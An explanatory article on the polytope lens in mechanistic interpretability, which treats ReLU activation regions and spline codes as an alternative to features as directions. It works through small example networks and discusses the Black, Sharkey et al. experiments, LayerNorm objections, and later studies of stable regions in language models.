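# The polytope lens: activation regions as an alternative to features as directions

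## What is a polytope in a neural network?

The polytope lens is a way of describing what an artificial neural network has learned. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network by taking its internal computation apart. Any such explanation has to describe the network in terms of some basic unit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022), a paper from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tentatively proposes a region of the space of possible activations, inside which the rest of the network acts as one simple function. The argument for using regions starts from problems with two older choices of unit, the single neuron and the direction.

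### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by learned weights, adds the results together with a learned constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function that matters most here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If a layer has 500 neurons, its response to an input is a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

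A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as fur in a photograph. Researchers disagree about what kind of object in activation space represents a feature. The simplest hypothesis is one neuron per feature, which fits many neurons but fails for many others. In InceptionV1, a widely studied image classifier, Black and colleagues show a neuron that responds to dog noses, metal poles and possibly boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, but also to adjectives like "small" and "tired" and to some prepositions. Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic, while neurons that respond to only one thing are called monosemantic.

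A direction is a linear combination of neurons. On the features-as-directions view, the direction of an activation vector represents its meaning, and its length represents the strength. A neuron may then be polysemantic because several feature directions include it.

This works cleanly as long as there are no more features than neurons, since every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must use directions that are not at right angles, an arrangement that goes by the name of superposition. The price is interference: activity that belongs to one feature also shows up, more weakly, along the directions of others. ReLU can suppress much of it. Suppose neuron A stands for cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B for dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are on, a car neuron in a later layer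 can get enough input to pass its threshold, while a clock neuron, with support from A alone, stays at zero. (The example comes from Black and colleagues.)

A network in superposition depends on ReLU setting negative inputs to zero. A list of directions omits this behavior, but the polytope construction starts from it.

### From one neuron to a region

A ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ outputs $\max(0,\, w\cdot x+b)$ on an input vector $x$. The points where $w\cdot x+b=0$ form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The weights fix the hyperplane's orientation, and the bias then fixes its position. The neuron is on and outputs $w\cdot x+b$ on one side of the hyperplane, and is off and outputs zero on the other. Each output is an affine function of $x$, meaning it multiplies $x$ by fixed weights and adds a constant.

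The hyperplanes from a layer's neurons divide the space into pieces. Within a piece, no neuron switches on or off. Each piece is an intersection of half-spaces, so it has flat sides and is convex, meaning the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Such a shape is called a polytope, and here the term includes shapes that extend infinitely in some directions.

Inside any one piece formed by the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of $x$, so a second-layer neuron's boundary is also flat there. In the next piece the affine functions are slightly different, so the boundary continues at another angle. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that a neuron's boundary bends only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and that the regions remain convex however many layers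 there are.

The map inside a region has an explicit formula. Let layer $k$ have weight matrix $W_k$ and bias vector $b_k$, and let $D_k$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Applying ReLU is then the same as multiplying by $D_k$, and $K$ layers in a row give

$$f(x)=Ax+c,\qquad A=D_KW_K\cdots D_2W_2\,D_1W_1,\qquad c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(D_KW_K\cdots D_{k+1}W_{k+1}\big)D_k\,b_k .$$

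If the last layer has no ReLU, as with the output scores of a classifier, $D_K$ is the identity matrix. The matrices $D_k$ depend on $x$ only through which neurons are on, so every point in a region shares the same $A$ and $c$. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) gave the diagonal-matrix form for a single hidden layer in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) derived a closed formula for any depth in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, and used it to rewrite small classifiers, without approximation, as collections of linear classifiers, one for each polytope.

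Writing the diagonals of $D_1,\dots,D_K$ one after another gives a string of ones and zeros, which Black and colleagues call the spline code of the polytope. The code identifies both the region and a path through the network, because it shows which neurons are active. It is defined for a chosen run of consecutive layers, and the polytopes divide the input space of the first layer in that run. Extending the run to later layers adds neurons and boundaries, which makes the polytopes smaller.

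### A network small enough to write out

Let a network have two inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3).$$

The first neuron's boundary is the vertical line $x_1=0$, and the second's is the sloping line $x_1+x_2=3$. The two lines cross at (0, 3) and divide the plane into four regions.

| Code | Region | Output $(h_1,h_2)$ | Rows of $A$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
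| 00 | $x_1\le 0$ and $x_1+x_2\le 3$ | $(0,\;0)$ | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 10 | $x_1>0$ and $x_1+x_2\le 3$ | $(x_1,\;0)$ | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | $x_1\le 0$ and $x_1+x_2>3$ | $(0,\;x_1+x_2-3)$ | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, −3) |
| 11 | $x_1>0$ and $x_1+x_2>3$ | $(x_1,\;x_1+x_2-3)$ | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, −3) |

For example, the point (2, 4) has code 11. Its map gives (2, 6) + (0, −3) = (2, 3), the same result as running the two neurons directly.

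A second-layer neuron $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-2)$ has its boundary where $h_1+h_2=2$. From the table, this is the vertical line $x_1=2$ in region 10, $2x_1+x_2=5$ in region 11, and $x_1+x_2=5$ in region 01. The neuron has no boundary in region 00, since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero there. The three pieces form a continuous line that bends at (2, 1) and (0, 5). Both bends lie on first-layer boundaries, as the theorem requires.

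The new line splits three of the four regions, making seven, each with a three-digit code. Region 110 is a triangle with corners (0, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 5), and the other six are unbounded. The eighth code, 001, never occurs because when both first-layer neurons are off, $g$ receives −2 and is off too.

The final output $g$ is zero throughout four of the seven regions (000, 100, 010 and 110), so they would look like a single region to someone who saw only the output. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions, on which the same neurons are on, from linear regions, on which the network's output follows one affine function. A linear region can contain several activation regions and need not be convex. For typical weights the two counts are close, but spline codes identify activation regions.

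### How many regions there are

A network with $M$ neurons has $2^M$ conceivable codes. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, one of the papers that made ReLU popular, already noted that $N$ such units without biases can cut the surface of a sphere into $2^N$ regions, with a different linear model in each, provided the sphere has at least $N$ dimensions. With fewer dimensions some codes become impossible. For one layer of $m$ neurons on $n$ inputs, Pascanu and colleagues take the maximum from classical geometry:

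$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}.$$

Two neurons on two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as in the table. Three neurons give 7, one fewer than the 8 possible codes. Pascanu and colleagues also showed that stacked layers can have a far higher maximum number of regions than a single layer with the same number of neurons.

Hanin and Rolnick found that ordinary networks fall far short of these upper limits. For a network with random weights, $N$ neurons and $n$ inputs (where $N$ is at least $n$), they proved that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most $(TN)^n/n!$. The constant $T$ depends on how steeply the neurons respond and how tightly their biases cluster, and depth does not appear in the formula. For a network with two inputs and 96 neurons in three layers, their estimate is $96^2/2=4{,}608$ regions, compared with roughly $8\times10^{28}$ conceivable codes.

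Training barely changed the number of regions in their experiments. Even when networks memorised random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions ought to help, the count stayed within a small factor of its starting value. Similarly, one of Chu and colleagues' networks had two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, which gives about 4.2 million conceivable codes, but its 20,000 training points fell into 266 polytopes.

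The bound rules out very little for a network of realistic size, because its exponent is the number of inputs. For example, one of the spaces that Black and colleagues study, which feeds into a late layer of InceptionV1, has 40,768 dimensions. The theorem also assumes that no two connections share a weight, which is false of convolutional networks such as InceptionV1. Hanin and Rolnick expected the result to carry over but had not checked the details. Real networks probably have far fewer polytopes than they could have, but still far more than anyone could inspect one at a time.

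### Smooth activation functions

The construction so far relies on the kink in ReLU. Many networks, including most language models, use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which bend gradually and so have no sharp boundary between on and off.

A ReLU neuron computes the larger of two affine functions, 0 and $w\cdot x+b$. Which one is larger depends on which side of the hyperplane $w\cdot x+b=0$ the input $x$ lies. Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk built a general theory of deep networks on this observation in *Mad Max* (2018) and a companion paper, and Black and colleagues rely most heavily on this work. In their theory, each neuron is a "max-affine spline", the maximum of a set of affine functions, and a network is a composition of layers of these splines.

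Later that year, *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) replaced the choice of the larger function with a probability. With $z=w\cdot x+b$, the hard version gives the "on" function weight 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The soft version gives it weight $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and gives the "off" function the remainder. The weighted average of the two functions is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, an activation function already in use called the sigmoid-gated linear unit. Adding a parameter that steepens the sigmoid produces another activation function, swish, which approaches ReLU as the sigmoid gets steeper.

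Black and colleagues extend the same treatment to GELU. Each digit of the spline code becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the map at a point becomes a blend of the maps of all the regions, weighted by how strongly the point belongs to each. With the sigmoid weight above, a neuron at $z=4$ has a digit of 0.98, so a code of only 0s and 1s is nearly right well away from a boundary. At $z=0.5$ the digit is 0.62, and even small steps change the blend. For smooth networks, the claim that one affine map applies throughout a region is therefore an approximation, and a poor one near the region's boundaries. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, pose another difficulty because their attention layers multiply activations from different positions in the text. Black and colleagues left that as an open question.

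### From regions to features

There are too many polytopes to treat each one as a feature, so the proposal relies on how neighbouring polytopes relate to each other. Two polytopes that share a boundary normally have codes that differ in one digit, because one neuron switches on or off at that boundary. Their Hamming distance, the number of digits in which their codes differ, is then 1.

If neuron $j$ turns on and no other neuron switches, $A$ changes by $u v^{\top}$, where $v$ holds the effective weights from $x$ to neuron $j$ and $u$ holds the effective weights from neuron $j$ to the output. The two polytopes' maps agree on the boundary between them, because the neuron's sum is zero there, and beyond it their difference grows in proportion to the neuron's activity. In a network with thousands of neurons, the two maps will usually be similar, because only one neuron's contribution differs.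 Black and colleagues conclude that the Hamming distance between two codes corresponds, in expectation, to the difference between their maps. They suggest measuring this difference with the Frobenius norm of the change in $A$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The argument holds only in expectation, and it needs the assumption, which Black and colleagues state, that no neuron's weights are unusually large. A code records whether each neuron is on, but not the size of its weights. In the two-neuron example, a step from region 10 to region 11 changes $A$ by an amount with norm 1.4. If we replace the second neuron with $\mathrm{ReLU}(100(x_1+x_2-3))$, the boundary and the codes of the four regions stay the same, but the norm of that change rises to 141.

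Given that assumption, a network can treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby polytopes. Black and colleagues therefore define a feature as "a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations". They set no threshold for "nearby" or "similar", so in practice a clustering algorithm has to set the boundaries between features.

Earlier work gave some evidence that the codes hold this kind of information. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) recorded only which neurons were on in the last hidden layer of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In one such network, the resulting strings of 1,000 ones and zeros formed ten clusters, one for each digit, while the strings from an untrained network showed no structure. Classifying 10,000 test images by finding the most similar strings gave 158 errors, compared with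 161 for the network's own output layer. On a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, with a related type of network, the strings gave 43.6% errors and the full activations 37.5%, so discarding the magnitudes lost some useful information.

Directions still matter in the polytope view. Within one polytope the network is affine, so a step in a given direction has the same effect from any starting point, and the two views agree. Vectors in nearby polytopes also tend to point in similar directions. Black and colleagues therefore present polytopes as an amendment to the features-as-directions view. They concede that polytopes are much harder to reason about and would have to predict more to justify the added difficulty. The two views can differ only when an activation crosses polytope boundaries, which can happen even if only its length changes.

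## Why might directions not be enough?

On the features-as-directions view, the length of an activation vector gives only the strength of a feature. If so, multiplying all the activations at one layer by the same positive number should change only the network's confidence, not its answer. Black and colleagues tested this on an image classifier. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

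In a network made only of matrix multiplications, multiplying one layer's activations by a positive number $s$ would multiply every output score by $s$, so the highest score would stay the highest. In a ReLU network, the same scaling can push a later neuron's sum past zero. That neuron then starts to contribute, which changes the direction of the vector at the next layer even though the direction of the scaled vector is unchanged.

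The two-neuron network $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3)$ is enough to show this. Give it two output scores, $A=h_1$ and $B=2h_2$, and let the higher score be the answer. Start from the input (1, 1) and multiply it by $s$:

| $s$ | Input | Code | $(h_1,h_2)$ | $A$ | $B$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | boundary | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | A |
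| 1.75 | (1.75, 1.75) | 11 | (1.75, 0.5) | 1.75 | 1 | A |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 11 | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 11 | (4, 5) | 4 | 10 | B |

The second neuron turns on at $s=1.5$. Above that point, $B=4s-6$, which exceeds $A=s$ once $s$ passes 2. By $s=4$, the hidden vector has rotated 51 degrees.

The code and the answer change at different lengths, and sometimes only the code changes. Along the direction (1, −0.5), for example, the second neuron turns on at $s=6$, but $B$ is then $s-6$, which is always less than $A=s$, so the answer stays the same.

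### The distribution of validity

Black and colleagues argue that the view of features as directions is incomplete, not that directions are meaningless. They found that the wrong answers were often related to the right ones (a cheetah is still a big cat), and they count this in favour of directions. But the view needs what they call a "distribution of validity", a range of activations within which a direction represents the right feature, and it offers no way to find that range. They want to know the range because a network may behave unpredictably outside it.

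In the small network, the range of lengths over which answer A holds depends on the direction. It holds up to $s=2$ along (1, 1), up to $s=6$ along (1, 0), and at every length along (1, −1), because $x_1+x_2$ stays at zero there. Any single limit on length would be too strict for some directions or too loose for others. The polytope lens uses region boundaries as a guide instead, and predicts that a direction's meaning will change where the vector crosses many of them. The paper's own measurements only partly supported this prediction.

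Some readers thought the experiment unfair because they saw no reason for meaning to survive when someone stretches an activation far beyond anything the network normally produces. Black and colleagues agree that it shouldn't, and say that this is a main reason for looking at polytopes. Anyone who makes the objection has already accepted that directions keep their meaning only within some range. Lee Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, made the same argument in the comments on LessWrong, the forum where Conjecture first published the work. On this account, the result is surprising only to someone who believes that directions keep their meaning at any distance, so the claim is fairly modest and its force depends on how many people believe that.

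### The part played by the constants

The change from A to B depends on the constant −3. Without it, the second neuron becomes $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, and both boundaries pass through the origin. The input (1, 1) then gives $A=1$ and $B=4$, and (4, 4) gives $A=4$ and $B=16$. The answer is B and the code is 11 at every length.

The same holds at any depth. For positive $s$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz)=s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying the input of a ReLU network with no biases by $s$ also multiplies its output by $s$. The network's regions are wedges that meet at the origin, so lengthening a vector keeps it in the same wedge. Sharkey conceded in the forum discussion that polytopes are essentially directions if all the boundaries pass through the origin.

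If we keep the −3 but remove the ReLUs, the score $B$ is $4s-6$ at every length and still overtakes $A$ at $s=2$. Stretching the input therefore changes the network's answer even though this version has no polytope boundaries. So a change in classification from cougar to cheetah is, on its own, weak evidence that polytopes matter, since biases could produce the same switch without them.

The ReLU makes the effect of each further step depend on $s$. Raising $s$ by 1 always adds 1 to $A$, but it adds nothing to $B$ below $s=1.5$ and 4 above it. Without the ReLU, the same step would add 4 to $B$ everywhere. A sharper version of the cougar experiment would therefore compare the affine maps at the two lengths as well as the two answers.

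A ReLU network without biases is still not linear. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, but the output for a sum of two inputs can differ from the sum of their outputs. In the version without the −3, the input (1, −2) gives the hidden vector (1, 0), and (0, 3) gives (0, 3). The sum of the inputs is (1, 1), which gives (1, 2), while the two hidden vectors add up to (1, 3).

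### Directions at every layer

One reader on the forum replied that the directions view never required the whole network to be linear. The reader said that researchers interpret directions after each nonlinearity, and that the job of interpretability is to work out how the nonlinear step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. The view needs nonlinearities, because a purely linear layer can only recombine the directions it receives and cannot create new ones.

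This reply works well for the small network, where the statement "$h_2$ turns on once $x_1+x_2$ passes 3" accounts for the whole table without mentioning regions. It also shows that a direction's meaning is ambiguous. If a direction means whatever property of the input normally produces it, then stretching the cougar's activations by hand doesn't change their meaning, and the cheetah result is only a fact about later layers. If the meaning includes what later layers do with the direction, then stretching the activations does change it. Black and colleagues need the second reading, and their definition of a feature already assumes it because it is based on the transformation that a group of polytopes implements.

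On either reading, predicting the network's behaviour requires accounting for the later layers, which means knowing which thresholds an activation will pass. This is trivial with two neurons but may be very hard with thousands of neurons and many features present at once, because interference between features also counts towards each threshold. This is the case where polytopes would have to be useful.

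The same reader also objected that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights. Polytopes follow mathematically from the architecture, so their existence cannot show that they carry meaning. (The same is true of directions, which a random network also has.) Supporting the lens requires evidence that training places the polytope boundaries in a way that follows meaning. Counting the regions is unlikely to provide it, since Hanin and Rolnick found that training barely changes their number.

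A later forum post, *On polytopes*, makes the point with an example. Suppose a drawing program can draw only straight lines, and someone uses it to approximate a sine curve by joining randomly chosen points on the curve. The length of any one segment depends on which points were chosen and reveals almost nothing about the sine function. Averages over many segments can be informative, because a good approximation needs more and shorter segments where the curve bends sharply. The post concludes that individual polytopes are mostly noise and that their density is a rough measure of curvature. This is an argument against reading meaning into a single polytope, but it is a weaker objection to Black and colleagues' actual proposal, in which a feature is a whole group of polytopes.

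### Studying the functions instead

Another reader asked what polytopes add to a description of the functions that the layers compute, since each polytope is one linear piece of such a function. One can compare the function's derivative before and after stretching a vector to see whether the vector's effect has changed, without counting boundaries. This also works for smooth activation functions, which have no sharp boundaries. The cougar result is unsurprising from this angle, because stretching the activations gives later layers inputs they weren't trained on.

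Sharkey answered that spline codes with values between 0 and 1 already extend the lens to smooth functions, and agreed that the experiment's result can be explained in several ways. But Sharkey and the reader disagreed about what a feature is. The reader took a feature to be a description of the inputs that drive some combination of neurons close to its maximum, an assumption the paper aims to relax.

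The two proposals are closer than they seem in this exchange. Inside a polytope, the network's derivative is the matrix of its affine map, so a change in the derivative is a change in that matrix. The Hamming distance between codes only estimates this change.

The derivative is also more exact than the spline code because it reflects the size of a neuron's weights, which the code leaves out. The code does record which neurons switched, which the derivative doesn't, and explaining the mechanism requires that information. But the derivative seems better for measuring how far a direction stays valid.

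### LayerNorm

InceptionV1, the classifier in the cougar experiment, has no LayerNorm. In language models, which attract most of the interest in interpretability, LayerNorm considerably changes the argument from scale.

A transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. In models built like GPT-2, LayerNorm prepares the vector before each reading. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries from every entry and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

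$$\mathrm{LN}(r)=\frac{r-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. (The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and a learned rescaling and shift that one can fold into the next layer's weights.) Multiplying $r$ by a positive number $s$ multiplies both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by $s$, so $s$ cancels. For example, (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) both become (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). All positive multiples of a vector land on the same point, and every output has the same length, so the points lie on a sphere.

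The reader who defended directions saw LayerNorm as a serious difficulty for polytopes. Rescaling a vector preserves its direction but could move it into a different region with a different meaning. The scaling factor depends on everything in the residual stream, so it would be hard for a network to compensate, and training should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Sharkey found this reasonable and said that the authors had not thought much about LayerNorm. It remained open whether this pressure is strong enough for researchers to ignore polytopes.

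Some GPT-2 models seem to have one direction in the residual stream with a very large magnitude, and Noa Nabeshima suggested that it might preserve information about scale through LayerNorm. Suppose that the stream has a fixed component of 100 and, at right angles to it, a feature of strength 1 or 2. Rescaling the whole vector to length 1 makes the feature about 0.01 or 0.02, so the doubling survives. Without the fixed component, the feature would be 1 in both cases. It is still a guess that the models use the direction for this purpose.

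*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, by ojorgensen, later made the objection precise. MLP layers are the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer. The neurons' boundaries still divide the space, but after LayerNorm only the surface of the sphere matters. If the residual stream is three-dimensional, the possible points form a circle. The boundaries cut the circle into arcs, and one affine map applies on each arc. A vector's position on the circle depends only on its direction, so lengthening the vector cannot move it across a boundary.

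In this claim, "monosemantic" means that an MLP layer applies the same affine map to every vector in a set, not that something responds to one kind of thing, which is the usual sense. A direction that responded to both dog noses and metal poles could still pass ojorgensen's test. The result therefore rules out a change of length as a source of changing meaning, but it doesn't rule out ordinary polysemanticity.

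LayerNorm also changes the shape of the regions. As Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm* describes, normalisation keeps a vector's direction but bends lines and planes. A flat boundary on the normalised vectors generally corresponds to a curved cone in the residual stream, with its tip at the origin. Like dropping the −3 from the small network, LayerNorm turns every region into a bundle of directions. But the regions no longer have flat sides, and some are not convex, so they are not strictly polytopes.

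A comment on ojorgensen's post identified a larger limitation. The argument covers a stream that contains a single direction, but a real stream contains many features at once. Strengthening one feature while the others stay fixed rotates the whole vector, and LayerNorm does not undo a rotation. For example, two features at right angles with strengths 3 and 1 have values of 0.95 and 0.32 after the vector is rescaled to length 1. If the second feature's strength rises to 4, the rescaled values become 0.6 and 0.8. A neuron that turns on when the second value exceeds 0.7 would then switch on, so a feature's strength can still change which affine map applies.

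ojorgensen accepted the point and proposed an experiment: rotate a normalised vector gradually towards some direction and measure how smoothly the MLP layer's output changes. The commenter had wondered whether many other features, each nudging the vector a little, might cancel out. Smooth changes would support that idea and suggest that researchers can do without polytopes in these layers. Abrupt ones would favour the lens.

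Even uniform scaling matters again beyond the first layer. LayerNorm rescales the copy that a layer reads, but the layer adds its output $m$ to the original stream, so the new stream is

$$r' = r + m(\mathrm{LN}(r)).$$

If we replace $r$ by $sr$, the output $m$ stays the same and the sum becomes $sr+m$, which points in a different direction. Suppose that $r$ is (3, 0) and the layer adds (0, 3), measured along two directions that LayerNorm's centring does not change. The new stream is (3, 3), at 45 degrees to the original. With $r$ ten times as long, it is (30, 3), at about 6 degrees. The next layer receives a different direction and may apply a different affine map to it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on transformer language models, makes the related general point that adding layer outputs to the stream does not make it linear in any sense that is of much use to researchers.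 Length is guaranteed to be irrelevant only for one MLP layer at a time, and stretching the stream can still change the model's final answer.

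## Do polytopes line up with meaning?

The case for the lens depends on whether a trained network's polytope boundaries fall where meaning changes. Black and colleagues derived three predictions from this idea and tested them on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. They report that the evidence supported two predictions and part of the third.

### Clusters of activations and codes

According to the polytope lens, a polysemantic direction overlaps several regions, each with a single meaning. To find such regions, Black and colleagues collected activations from many inputs and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which groups densely packed points. They reasoned that a network transforms nearby activations in similar ways because the function it computes is approximately smooth, and that inputs it transforms similarly probably have similar meanings.

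Most of the clusters seemed to have one meaning. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, some corresponded to particular kinds of animal. Later layers of GPT-2 small had clusters for DNA sequences and for specific emotional states. Clustering the spline codes instead of the activations also worked. One cluster in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and clusters in later layers contained decimal points, spans of time, or terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising, because a code leaves out the size of each activation. They explain that each digit of the code restricts the activation to one side of a boundary, and thousands of these constraints together confine it to a small region.

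People judged whether a cluster had one meaning by reading samples from it. Black and colleagues call most of the clusters monosemantic but don't give a count, and their label for one GPT-2 cluster ends in a question mark.

A more serious objection is that Black and colleagues clustered whole activation vectors. In reply to a question on LessWrong, they explained that they had used all 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, and all the channels at one image position in InceptionV1. The reader who had asked then pointed out that it is fairly intuitive for a network to map similar inputs to similar vectors. It would be much more surprising if projecting the activations onto a single polysemantic direction, which leaves one number per input, produced meaningful clusters. The paper reports no such test, so the surprising half of the claim remains open. We would also expect the clusters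 they found if features were directions, since inputs that share features have similar vectors. The prediction is also hard to falsify as worded, because it requires only that the regions have a nonzero inner product with the direction, which is true of almost any region and any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

A stronger version of the lens would predict that even the cleanest directions change meaning with length, because they also cross many polytope boundaries. Black and colleagues tested this in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, using 64 directions found with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates activations as sums of a few vectors with no negative entries. For each direction, they looked at which spline-code clusters contained the activations most closely aligned with it. Alignment ignores length, so a direction whose meaning varied with length should have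 matched a mixture of unrelated clusters. But the directions were largely monosemantic, and the same procedure gave monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. The plots omit the smallest clusters and the weakly aligned activations, where unrelated meanings are most likely to appear. The result still counts against the strong version, and Black and colleagues accept that some feature directions stay coherent across all the polytopes of a layer.

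### Boundaries between classes

We should expect more boundaries between different things than between similar ones, for two reasons. First, ReLU suppresses interference, so a network should place boundaries between features whose directions overlap. Second, an affine map cannot make two classes linearly separable if they aren't already, but a ReLU can because it folds the space, so boundaries should collect near the borders between classes.

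Pictures of different classes also produce activations that are further apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries whatever they mean. Black and colleagues therefore measured polytope density, the number of differing digits in the two spline codes divided by the distance between the two activations:

$$\text{density}(x,y)=\frac{\text{Hamming distance between the codes of } x \text{ and } y}{\lVert x-y\rVert}.$$

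In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, gave t(1873.3) = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. A version of the network with random weights did not show this pattern. Black and colleagues call the difference small, and it looks larger in their chart because the axis starts at 80%. It grew in layers closer to the output, as they expected, because later layers represent features that images of a class are more likely to share. Two photographs of dogs may share few of the lines and curves that early layers represent, but both contain fur and a dog's face.

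The measure compares only the two endpoints, so it misses any neuron that switches and then switches back. The small network from the first section has such a neuron, $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-2)$. On the line from (2.5, 0) to (−1.5, 7), $g$ is on at both ends and off at the midpoint, so the endpoints' codes differ in only two digits even though the line crosses four boundaries. The measure also gives every neuron the same weight, regardless of how much it affects the output.

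Dividing by distance also corrects for distance only if crossings increase in proportion to it. Suppose the boundaries have random orientations and all pass through the origin. The number of crossings between two vectors of equal length is then proportional to the angle between them, while the straight-line distance grows more slowly. The density of crossings would be 11% higher between two vectors at right angles than between two nearly parallel ones. Training tends to spread the classes apart, so this effect could produce a small gap in a trained network and none in an untrained one, even if the boundaries had nothing to do with meaning. Real boundaries do not all pass through the origin, and it is unclear how much of the gap this effect explains. The untrained network is also an imperfect control, because its activations converge on the same output for different inputs, as Black and colleagues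 note in an appendix.

They also measured density along paths between pairs of images. In one early layer, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most often, though they describe the trend as relatively weak. In later layers, density was more even along the path. This is slightly at odds with the prediction, since the endpoint measure found its largest class differences in those layers.

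### A shell around the origin

Black and colleagues tested whether scaling an activation changes its meaning where boundaries are dense. They scaled the activations for two images up and down in an early layer of InceptionV1 and plotted boundary density alongside the class scores. The density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation, then fell as the vector grew longer. But the network's output kept changing at large lengths, where there were few boundaries.

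They found the same peak in every direction they tried, as if a shell of dense boundaries surrounded the origin. They concluded that boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the peak also appeared when they replaced the activation with random noise. The untrained network had no peak, so training does create the shell. But the shell looks much the same in meaningless directions, so it is not good evidence about the limits of any particular feature.

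The small network helps explain why the outer limit is missing. Along (1, 1), its answer changed only after the vector had passed the last boundary in that direction. Beyond that boundary, every class score changes linearly as the vector grows, and the score with the largest slope eventually becomes the highest. The answer can therefore change far from the origin even when there is no boundary nearby.

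### Stable regions in language models

Later researchers started from the other end, by looking for regions in which a model's output barely changes and only then asking how these relate to polytopes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word), which gave two vectors $A$ and $B$. They then ran the first prompt again with a blend of the two vectors in place of $A$, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved:

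$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert ,$$

where $F$ stands for the rest of the model and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps.

If the model responded evenly, $d$ would rise in a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, it roughly did for prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". For prompts that called for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve stayed flat, jumped, and went flat again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them.

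They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models. The curves were close to straight in models with random weights and sharpened during training. Training therefore produces the stable regions, although polytopes exist even in models with random weights.

A stable region is also far larger than a polytope. The MLP neurons in Qwen2 have gates, whose sign roughly corresponds to a ReLU neuron being on or off. Janiak and colleagues compared the signs of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B at the two ends of a path. Typically, hundreds or thousands differed on paths that seemed to cross a single stable-region boundary. This is a low estimate of the number of polytope boundaries crossed, since it covers one layer and again compares only endpoints.

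*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) also suggests that polytopes divide activations finely. In a two-layer transformer with ReLU neurons, 220,738 sampled activations fell into 67,313 different on-off patterns in the first layer and 145,834 in the second. On average, each pattern covered about three samples in the first layer and 1.5 in the second.

A single polytope looks much too small to be a unit of meaning, because crossing hundreds of boundaries can leave a model's output almost unchanged. This is compatible with Black and colleagues' definition of a feature as a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps. A stable region could be such a group, with every map nearly flat along the directions tested. But identifying the group would depend mostly on the model's output, because the codes alone would not show which of the thousands of boundaries matter.

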